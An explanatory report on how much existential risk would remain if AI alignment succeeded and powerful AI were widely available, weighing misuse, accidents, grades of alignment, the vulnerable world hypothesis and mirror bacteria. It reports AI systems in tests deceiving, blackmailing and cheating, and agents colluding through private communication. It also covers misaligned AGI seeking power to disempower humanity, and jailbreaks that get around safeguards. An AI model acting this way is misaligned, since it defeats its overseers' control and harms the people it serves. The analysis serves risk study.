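# How much existential risk would remain if AI alignment succeeded and powerful AI were widely available

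## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what some person or group wants it to do. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind this work to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the behaviour that results does not always match what they intended. Much of the writing on existential risk from AI concerns that mismatch, and the possibility that a very capable system with the wrong goals would disempower humanity or kill everyone.

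Some people expect that if AI alignment succeeds, so that AI systems reliably do what people want, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe will fall to almost nothing, even if everybody has access to powerful AI.

If they are right, solving alignment is enough, so money and talent should go there first, and any pause in AI development could end once researchers solved it. If they are wrong, a world with perfectly obedient AI would still need other protections, such as limits on who can use it or defences against people who abuse it. Those take years to build, so work on them would have to start before alignment was finished.

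### The terms

*Alignment* means that a system tries to do what a particular party wants. An assistant that books the flight its user asked for, without quietly favouring one airline, is aligned with its user. The party whose wishes the system follows is the *alignment target*, which may be a user, a developer, a state or everyone. Choosing a target poses a dilemma, because a system aligned with its user will help a murderous user, and one that refuses is following someone else's wishes.

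Großmann also cautions that a bad outcome does not prove that a system was misaligned. An aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one can never hurt anyone the whole time it is in use. The alignment target has to be set before the outcome is known. Counting every disaster as an alignment failure after the fact makes the claim true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. A system that could do the desk work of both a chemist and a tax lawyer would meet only part of this definition. *Superintelligence* is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives an example from a single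 field, AlphaGo Master, a program so strong at the board game Go that Ke Jie, one of the best human players ever, called it a "God of Go". A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in every field.

The claim is about powerful AI, which need not mean superintelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, usefully describes powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on a task, and runs in millions of copies.

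An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023). A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. *Catastrophe* alone means an event that kills at least a million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed many times that number, and humanity recovered. Nielsen says he uses "xrisk" as shorthand for both kinds of event, which is fair in a talk. Judging the claim requires keeping them separate, because a plague that killed two hundred million people would be among the worst events in history but would not refute the claim.

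*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, as when a terrorist group uses an AI to help make a nerve agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* uses the term more broadly, to include reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, even by people who meant no harm.

Harm of that kind is better treated separately as an *accident*, meaning serious harm that nobody intended, caused by human error or ignorance while the AI does what it was asked. The clearest examples so far involve no AI. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout killed an uncertain number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. An AI that had faithfully helped with the design and shared the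 designers' ignorance would still have been aligned. Accidents are easy to overlook. Hadshar reports that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on misuse by bad actors and loss of control over advanced systems, and accidents fit neither category.

*Wide access* means that very many people can use a powerful AI system with little or no check on what they do with it, as they could if a capable model ran on an ordinary home computer. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone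 downloads the weights and runs the model on their own hardware.

### How small is "almost nothing"?

Testing the claim that "almost nothing" would remain of the risk requires a number. In this report, *near zero* means a chance of existential catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 over a century, given that alignment has succeeded and access is wide. If the risk were the same every year, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000 a year.

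The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment call, not based on any standard. It is a hundred times lower than the 10 percent chance of extinction that, according to Scher and colleagues, many experts attach to AI advances as a whole. Some readers will still find it too lax, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction has an expected toll of eight million deaths. Scher and colleagues also point out that the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and millions of times less deadly than extinction. Readers who prefer a stricter threshold can use one without changing the risk estimates compared against it.

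### What each side holds

The simplest argument for the claim is that a machine that does as it is told has no destructive impulses of its own. Amodei, who doesn't share this view, illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody worries will go rogue because the impulse would have no source. He answers that AI systems in tests have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated, and that training them is "more an art than a science". That is a good answer today, but it no longer applies once alignment has succeeded, as this report assumes. Even then, the vacuum-cleaner argument covers only harm that nobody asked for. A robot vacuum is safe even with a malicious owner because it can do very little except vacuum, and powerful AI would not be limited in that way.

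A better argument for the claim is that aligned AI would help remove the other dangers too. Nielsen disagrees with the conclusion but calls this the best sceptical response. Societies already have ways to stop people who want to kill on a large scale, such as controlling the equipment that makes biological material, screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and using the police and intelligence services. Superintelligent AI would help them do this.

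Two more versions of this thought appeared in replies to *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (Seth Herd, 2024), a post that describes a scenario in which obedient AGI spreads until someone orders it to take over. One reader argued that every major participant would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed system would warn its owner if an order led to disaster. Another argued that a system that truly follows instructions could be told "Do the right thing". This would work for a coalition that wanted the right thing done, but it wouldn't stop someone who chose to give a different instruction.

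The other side argues that obedient AI carries out whatever its users intend. Amodei asks his readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of fifty million geniuses, who might have hostile goals of their own. He lists a separate danger if they follow instructions, because they would then be "a country of mercenaries" and terrorists could hire some of them. He also lists separately the chance that a dictator or a company controls the whole country and uses it to seize power. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

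Nielsen goes further, arguing that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it, and that rogue AI is only the most discussed instance. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that some level of technology makes devastation almost certain unless governance becomes far stronger. He expects the strategy of fixing problems as they arise to work well in the short term but become much harder to defend later, because capability may jump faster than institutions can adapt.

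MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also worry about timing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. According to the version on Forethought's site, aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems but not all of them, partly because some would arrive before it did. This is a direct reply to the hope that superintelligence would help. How strong a reply it is depends on how long the gap between these problems and superintelligence lasts, and on what people can do with AI in the meantime.

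Großmann also denies that alignment is sufficient, but his argument contradicts the claim less directly than his title suggests. His examples include police forecasts that send ever more officers to the same streets and AI-written filings that overwhelm public offices. The example closest to existential risk is a small hacking group that uses individually harmless explanations to break into an unfamiliar system. These examples show that aligned systems can do damage, but none comes close to extinction, and a person could accept them all and still believe that the existential risk was near zero. Großmann's answer is that nobody can identify catastrophic risks in advance in so complex a society. This is a reason to be uncertain about the size of the risk, but it does not show that the risk is large.

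### One institute, two statements

Some of the people who fear AI most appear to accept the claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, regards human extinction as the default outcome of building superintelligence. On its website, MIRI calls for a stop to all AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

Großmann quotes that sentence as evidence that even the fiercest critics of AI treat alignment as something to solve once and for all, after which development can safely go on. This is a natural reading of the sentence, which gives only one condition for ending the halt.

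The institute's longer text does not support his claim. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, and they explain why the halt should last so long. Their first reason is that alignment is probably hard. Their second is that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, other problems would need attention, including human misuse of AI and the concentration of power, and world leaders will likely want at least years to deal with them. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include "strong misuse and proliferation controls" as well as a proven science of alignment, so in their view alignment alone would not be a reason to resume.

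Yet the same authors are closer to the optimists on the narrower question of survival. They write that AI used as a tool, for novel biological weapons or for oppression, may bring unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity "can probably survive them". They reserve the word "irreversible" for AI that acts autonomously. How close this brings them to the claim depends on what "probably" means. It could fairly describe a 95% chance of survival, but the remaining 5% risk would be fifty times the near-zero threshold.

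### What has to be estimated

The disagreement breaks down into six quantities, and judging the claim consists in estimating them:

- N: the number of people with unchecked access to a powerful AI system
- p: the chance, per year, that one such person attempts mass killing
- u: the chance that an attempt produces a working means of doing it
- a: the chance, per person and year, of an accident on that scale
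- d: the share of these attempts and accidents that defences stop before they become catastrophes
- x: the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, becomes existential

Misuse depends on N, p and u, while accidents depend on N and a. Both must then get past the defences, and most of what gets past them will still not end humanity's prospects. *Uplift*, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than without it, affects the risk through u.

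None of the six covers a war between states or a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts both as ways aligned AI could end in existential catastrophe, and thinks war is perhaps the most concerning. An estimate based on the six therefore covers only part of the remaining risk. The claim fails if that part alone exceeds 1 in 1,000, but a lower figure doesn't confirm it, because the risks from war and a seizure of power would still have to be added.

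Each argument above is mainly about one or two of these variables. People who hope for superintelligent help are hoping that d will be very close to one, and MIRI's "probably" is a guess about x. Amodei's mercenaries raise u. A tiny p would make the risk from misuse negligible but leave the risk from accidents unchanged, since an accident needs no ill will. A tiny x would make both risks negligible.

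## Settling what "alignment success" covers

Any estimate of the six quantities depends on what "alignment success" means. An aligned system may serve its user, its developer or everyone, so two people can disagree about the remaining risk only because they define success differently.

Nielsen describes a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design an airborne virus that spreads as fast as measles, kills as often as Ebola and evades known vaccine techniques, and then to help make and release it. If the system is able to do all this, whether it does depends on which of at least four things people mean when they call it aligned.

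### Four grades of success

| Grade | What happens to the request | Risks this removes | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system serves its user | It designs the virus | Harm from a system that pursues goals of its own | Misuse by anyone with access, accidents, war, seizure of power |
| 2. The system follows its developer's rules | It refuses, because the rules forbid it | Also most misuse by ordinary users | Misuse by the developer, by users who trick the system and by people with altered copies; accidents, war, seizure of power |
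| 3. The system serves the interests of everyone | It refuses, and would refuse its developer too | Also misuse by the developer, including a seizure of power with this system | Misuse of other systems and altered copies, accidents |
| 4. Every capable system in the world, altered copies included, serves everyone | No system anywhere helps | Also misuse of any other AI | Accidents, and harm that people do without AI |

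An AI system that simply does what its user wants is more useful to a cultist trying to make a virus than a misaligned one, because the work takes many steps and a system that often ignored his instructions would be little help.

Developers of commercial chatbots aim for the second grade. They train the chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal depends on recognising what the user wants. Großmann cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues (2026) in which an AI that can't tell honest users from malicious ones cannot fully help the honest without helping the malicious too. So the cultist would do better to pose as a vaccine researcher. He could also spread his questions over many conversations, because answers that are safe one at a time can add up to harmful information. Refusals also don't constrain the developer, who writes the rules. A developer, or a government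 that controls the developer, could still order the AI to help make the virus.

A system that served everyone would also refuse them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers should aim for such a system. Its "intent alignment" is close to the first grade. The post claims that existential risk would be much higher with intent-aligned AGI than with AGI aligned with democratically determined values, and that solving intent alignment first would make matters worse.

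The difficulty is that somebody has to work out what everyone's interests are. One proposal is to let a fair process decide, but Großmann replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The choice of process hardly matters for the cultist's virus, which almost any process would forbid, but it matters more for seizures of power, because people who seize power often claim to be acting for everyone.

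The fourth grade extends this to every capable system. Even that would not be enough if each system served only its own user, because the cultist's AI would be aligned with the cultist. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a world where all countries have agreed to deploy only intent-aligned systems, and still lists the distribution of power as an unsolved problem.

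Accidents remain possible at every grade. A system that served everyone would warn people about the dangers it could foresee, but it could not foresee them all. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes useful for causing harm. Nobody could have known this when the AI helped.

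### The alignment dilemma

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines whether alignment merely exchanges one catastrophe for another. The paper defines AGI as a system much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. It assumes that such a system could dominate humanity if it tried.

In the first case, this AGI is misaligned. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would probably have a reason to acquire them, and disempowering humanity would stop people from interfering. Some critics object that a moderate amount of power would serve most goals about as well as an extreme amount. Others object that AGI might act on a collection of learned habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are not persuaded by either objection, but they claim only that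 the argument for expecting a takeover is credible, not that it is established.

An aligned AGI poses a different danger from a misaligned one, according to the philosopher Simon Friederich. He argued in 2023 that complete alignment, by definition, commits an AGI to its operators' wishes, good or bad. The operators would then have the power that made the misaligned system dangerous. They could take control of everyone else by stealth, or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. If many people had access, any of them could try.

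This argument should trouble anyone who fears a takeover by misaligned AI, because an AGI that could disempower humanity in pursuit of its own goals could presumably also do so on someone's orders.

Friederich's argument seems to show that alignment brings a risk of misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the alignment target. An AGI aligned with one group gives no weight to outsiders' aims, so nothing limits how badly those outsiders fare. But if the target is all moral patients, meaning every being whose interests count morally, there are no such outsiders and the argument fails.

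That reply works only if the system serves its target as a whole. If "aligned with everyone" means that everyone can give it orders, the cultist can too, so widening the target increases the danger.

They also point out that alignment comes in degrees. With luck, a partly aligned system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough to carry out a malicious user's plan. With bad luck, partial success could leave both risks, because the system might be too unreliable to rule out a takeover and still obedient enough for a single act of misuse, which could be catastrophic if the system were very powerful.

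The last complication is that people's goals change over time. A system is *statically* aligned if its goals match its target's goals now, and *dynamically* aligned if they continue to match as those goals change. If a user works on vaccines in the spring and joins the cult in the summer, a statically aligned system would still be trying to make vaccines, whereas a dynamically aligned one would switch to making the virus. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. Static alignment can turn into misalignment when the target's goals change, which brings back the risk of a takeover.

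Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether today's training produces dynamic or static alignment. Teaching a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behaviour changes with the instructions, while training it on a fixed set of preferences looks static. An AI that reliably does what people want would have to be dynamically aligned, because people change their minds.

### Why the result is a tradeoff and not a proof

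Aligning AI to an inclusive target could, in principle, reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse more likely. Building AI that follows learned habits and doesn't plan might do the same. So whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse depends on which techniques developers use and who else can use them, not on the meaning of the word "alignment".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore examine the access that particular techniques require. Anyone who can send a model messages can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safeguards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, requires at least fine-tuning access. Representation engineering steers a model by changing its internal activity, so only developers can use it unless someone steals or publishes the weights.

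They conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques in a young field. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, because even if it always increased the risk of misuse, it could be worth having if it reduced the risk of a takeover by more.

### When only one project succeeds

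The first three grades describe a single system, but the world will contain many. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that one project's success would not stop others from failing at alignment, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too, and that projects with less and less computing power will join them over time.

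A safe system doesn't stop any of them. He says a sponge is also very safe, but building one won't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first successful project must use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of what would be needed.

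He is concerned about rivals whose AI is misaligned, but the argument also applies to rivals who align theirs with a malicious user or modify a copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* gives reasons to doubt that anyone would attempt a pivotal act. The people in charge might not have the nerve. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would be more likely to escalate to nuclear war.

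The comparison with a sponge leaves out what an aligned AGI could do for its owners, such as preparing defences against weaker systems. Yudkowsky thinks only prevention is enough, because a single failure would kill everyone. That follows if a later, weaker project could overpower everything that earlier, stronger ones had prepared. Whether it could do so depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the same amount of effort helps the attacker or the defender more.

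He also sets a very low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that did its job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if there are any survivors, alignment has been solved. By that standard, the world could solve alignment and still face a risk far above the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

### Does alignment work itself make misuse more likely?

Some critics blame alignment research directly, arguing that its techniques can serve any goal. RLHF works just as well if raters reward instructions for growing pathogens. The developers of constitutional AI, a similar method in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung).

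Even ordinary training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to a poisoner. Without that training, a model would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse harmful requests. Großmann also reports a suggestion by West and Aydin (2025) that the more sharply a model distinguishes good from bad, the easier it may be for an attacker to reverse the distinction.

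Some safety work avoids this drawback. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to subvert it, without making the model easier to steer towards new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it a good candidate for easing the tradeoff. They also expect that an AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

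But developers have reasons not to build such an AGI. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it after it has started work, but this also lets the wrong people repurpose it.

Yum (2024) drew the most drastic conclusion, that aligning AI probably makes people less safe on balance. He was criticising a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to build AI agents around language models. In his reply, Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but points out that the proposal's central claim was only that such agents reduce the chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AGI. For Yum to be right, alignment would have to add more risk through misuse than it removes by preventing a takeover, and the fact that alignment techniques can serve bad goals doesn't show that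 it does.

Nielsen argues that alignment work brings powerful AI to market sooner. Paul Christiano developed RLHF in the mid-2010s, and it was later crucial to the launch of ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, but ChatGPT was polite enough for the public. Its success helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects each further advance in alignment to make the next, more powerful system acceptable to customers and governments, and so to bring dangerous capabilities closer without strengthening the institutions that have to contain them. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

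In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript answering objections. Some readers had asked whether he wanted uncontrolled superintelligence. He answered that alignment is a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer, who needs it but will lose races by training nothing else. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes had objected that if one AI is going to dominate all others, then aligning it really is the goal. Nielsen replied that the market will pay for alignment work anyway, and that the work has probably hastened the arrival of such an AI while making it less likely that one AI ends up dominant.

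He also considers a sceptic who argues that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. But law, democracy and other institutions developed and helped a great deal. Nielsen accepts the example but thinks it foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough this time.

His reply to Byrnes weakens his charge against individual researchers. If companies can always find people to do profitable alignment work, adding or removing one researcher hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. That gives the researcher a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't show that their work has brought extinction closer. RLHF is also a single case, and nobody knows how long companies would have needed to make chatbots presentable by other means.

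Both charges are about whether to do alignment work, whereas the claim examined here assumes that work succeeds. They still affect the estimates. If the techniques can serve any goal, attackers get obedient AI too, which raises u. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is less time to build defences, which lowers d.

### Aligned parts and an unsafe whole

Großmann argues that even if every AI system served everyone, AI could still cause harm other than by accident, because alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups of them. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026), who built teams of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared cooperative objective and found that private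 communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and perform worse as a group. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

He concedes that such studies use different notions of alignment, and that none showed its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They are therefore weak evidence against a world in which every system really serves everyone. But they do suggest that testing systems one at a time could not show that such a world existed.

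His point about rare failures bears more directly on existential risk. If AI systems wrongly complied with only one request in ten million and received a billion requests a day, they would wrongly comply a hundred times a day. Most of these lapses would do little harm, but a patient cultist could keep rephrasing his request until a system complied. Großmann cites a supporting theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023). Within their framework, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a probability above zero.

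### Proving one grade and assuming another

The usual error is to argue that AI would be safe to give to everybody if it served everyone, and then apply that conclusion to AI that serves its user. AI that served everyone would, almost by definition, never help to kill everyone. But that is the fourth grade of alignment, and companies are learning to build something closer to the first and second, so their progress doesn't show that AI will soon be safe to give to everybody.

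The way companies talk about alignment makes the switch easy to miss. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that leading AI companies commonly favour a broad account of alignment. But these companies also have a financial incentive to align AI with its users, who will pay more for a system that suits them, even if this weakens measures against misuse.

Success at one grade could help bring about the next, because some people with obedient AI would surely use it to work out how to build AI that serves everyone. But the fourth grade also requires everyone with a capable system to adopt the result, or someone to stop those who refuse, and wide access makes both harder. People who hold a model's weights can decide for themselves whom their copy serves.

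Wide access also rules out most of the protection that refusals give, since a refusal that users cannot remove limits what they can do. The claim therefore has to hold for AI that serves its user, or for AI that refuses but exists in altered copies that don't. If every system served everyone rather than just its user, N would be zero for misuse, and the risk from AI would come mainly from accidents. With wide access to AI that serves its user, N includes everyone who can run a capable model, including the cultist.

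## Judging whether a small group could cause an existential catastrophe

The cultist's obedient AI matters for existential risk only if he could use it to end humanity's prospects. Nobody knows whether that is possible. The best-known discussion of the question is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers technology in general. Nielsen connects it to AI, arguing that superintelligence might quickly discover things that would otherwise take centuries, and that people could then use them without the expertise and resources such work takes today.

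### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. It also cannot put a ball back, meaning it cannot uninvent a technology.

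Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government that believed him could have closed every physics department, but some of the physicists it sent home would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the pessimistic one, societies would have split into factions and fought civil wars with nuclear weapons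 until nobody could build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

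- Limited capacity for preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance: no mechanism reliably gets countries to cooperate, particularly when their security is at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

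The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, because people could change the first two features, for instance through the far-reaching surveillance that Bostrom discusses.

He describes four types of vulnerability. In the first, illustrated by "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In the second, powerful states have a strong incentive to attack, as they would if whoever struck first in a nuclear war could escape retaliation. In the third, very many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In the fourth, a technology has a hidden danger that destroys people who use it in good faith. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, but if they had been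 wrong, using the bomb could have caused a catastrophe that nobody intended.

The danger from small groups depends on how hard a destructive act is and how much damage one success does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

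Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but it still isn't an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic countermeasures, and harm far short of extinction would justify them. He mentions a version of the hypothesis that ends in existential catastrophe but does not argue for it. He considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper gives good reasons to take devastation seriously but little evidence about extinction.

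### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen asks more narrowly whether there could be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and that could end humanity, or kill more than 90 percent of people. He presents this as Bostrom's hypothesis, but it is stricter. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but they would not be a recipe for ruin, because each bomb destroys only one city and hundreds of people would have to use one. A recipe for ruin could also exist without making devastation likely, if nobody who knew it wanted to use it. Nielsen's question is more useful for estimating x, because killing 90 percent of people is much closer to extinction than killing 15 percent.

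One reason to doubt that such recipes exist is that destruction usually takes effort roughly in proportion to its scale. Flattening ten cities with ordinary bombs takes about ten times as many bombers as flattening one, so small groups can do only limited harm. Nuclear weapons weakened this rule. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. A later American bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive power, or around $120,000 for the equivalent of the Hiroshima bomb. But destroying ten cities still takes at least ten bombs. The rule is therefore a good reason to worry less about small groups with bombs, but it gives little reassurance about contagious diseases, which spread without further effort from whoever released them.

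A sceptic could also say that if ending the world were easy, it would have happened by chance already. Nielsen answers that matter can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of them have occurred by chance in billions of years. Someone who understands the science doesn't search at random. This explains how a recipe for ruin could have gone undiscovered, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

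Nielsen accepts that Bostrom's hypothesis is also hard to test. Someone who invented a cheap technology and wiped out humanity with it would have shown that such technologies exist, but not that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers every technology that anyone might ever develop, which is far more than people can examine. Nielsen thinks it can still be more or less plausible given what people know. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd, until they learned enough chemistry to start one that burned everything. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but he uses the example to illustrate that a danger can stay invisible until people understand the science behind it.

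The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. This hypothesis is just as hard to test. He complains that many enthusiasts for technology treat it as obvious without ever defending it. He is right that it needs a defence, but any high estimate of the danger needs one too.

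### Engineered pandemics

A new contagious disease could certainly kill a million people, because natural ones have done so many times. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. Among the ways AI might help people make weapons, the experts were most concerned about biology that could unleash a pandemic. They ranked it ahead of chemical attacks, whose harm doesn't spread from person to person as a disease does.

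It is much less clear whether an engineered disease could end civilisation. Nielsen says nobody knows whether a virus as bad as the one his cultist wants can exist. He thinks there is a considerable chance that it can, because researchers are gradually getting better at combining dangerous traits. But the ability to infect nearly everyone is separate from the ability to kill nearly everyone, and a disease would need both to come close to causing extinction directly.

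### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two forms, which are mirror images of each other like left and right hands, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and so might the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria.

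In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extremely dangerous (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included researchers who had once led the effort to create mirror life, some of them with a $3 million US grant. They now argued that nobody should make it without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

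A mirror bacterium that spread well could kill far more than a million people. Of the candidates, it would also be the hardest for survivors to outlast. A human disease runs short of people to infect, but a mirror bacterium might persist in soil and water and attack crops and wild plants. Hanks, in the online magazine The Debrief, quotes the technical report's warning that such a bacterium could drive vulnerable species to extinction. The report also discusses releasing other mirror organisms to attack it, and concludes that there is "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

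There are also reasons for doubt. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that, according to British scientific advisers, the structure that hid the bacterium from immune systems might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can settle this by observation because no mirror bacterium exists.

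Mirror bacteria are also not cheap or easy to make. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that making them is not technically feasible at present, and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away even with extensive investment. That estimate would be too long if AI compressed a century of research into a few years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could. So mirror bacteria are not a recipe for ruin today, but they might become one if powerful, aligned AI were widely available.

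### Would society adapt in time?

People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and mirror life looks like an encouraging example. Scientists recognised the threat about a decade early and gave up work that some of them had spent years on. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) have since proposed legislation and treaties to keep it that way, and they advise treating countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

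Nielsen, too, has some sympathy with the optimists. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he recalls worrying in his youth about acid rain, the ozone hole and overpopulation, problems that society largely dealt with or that faded. He came to see "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people who don't know of a solution easily conclude that there is none.

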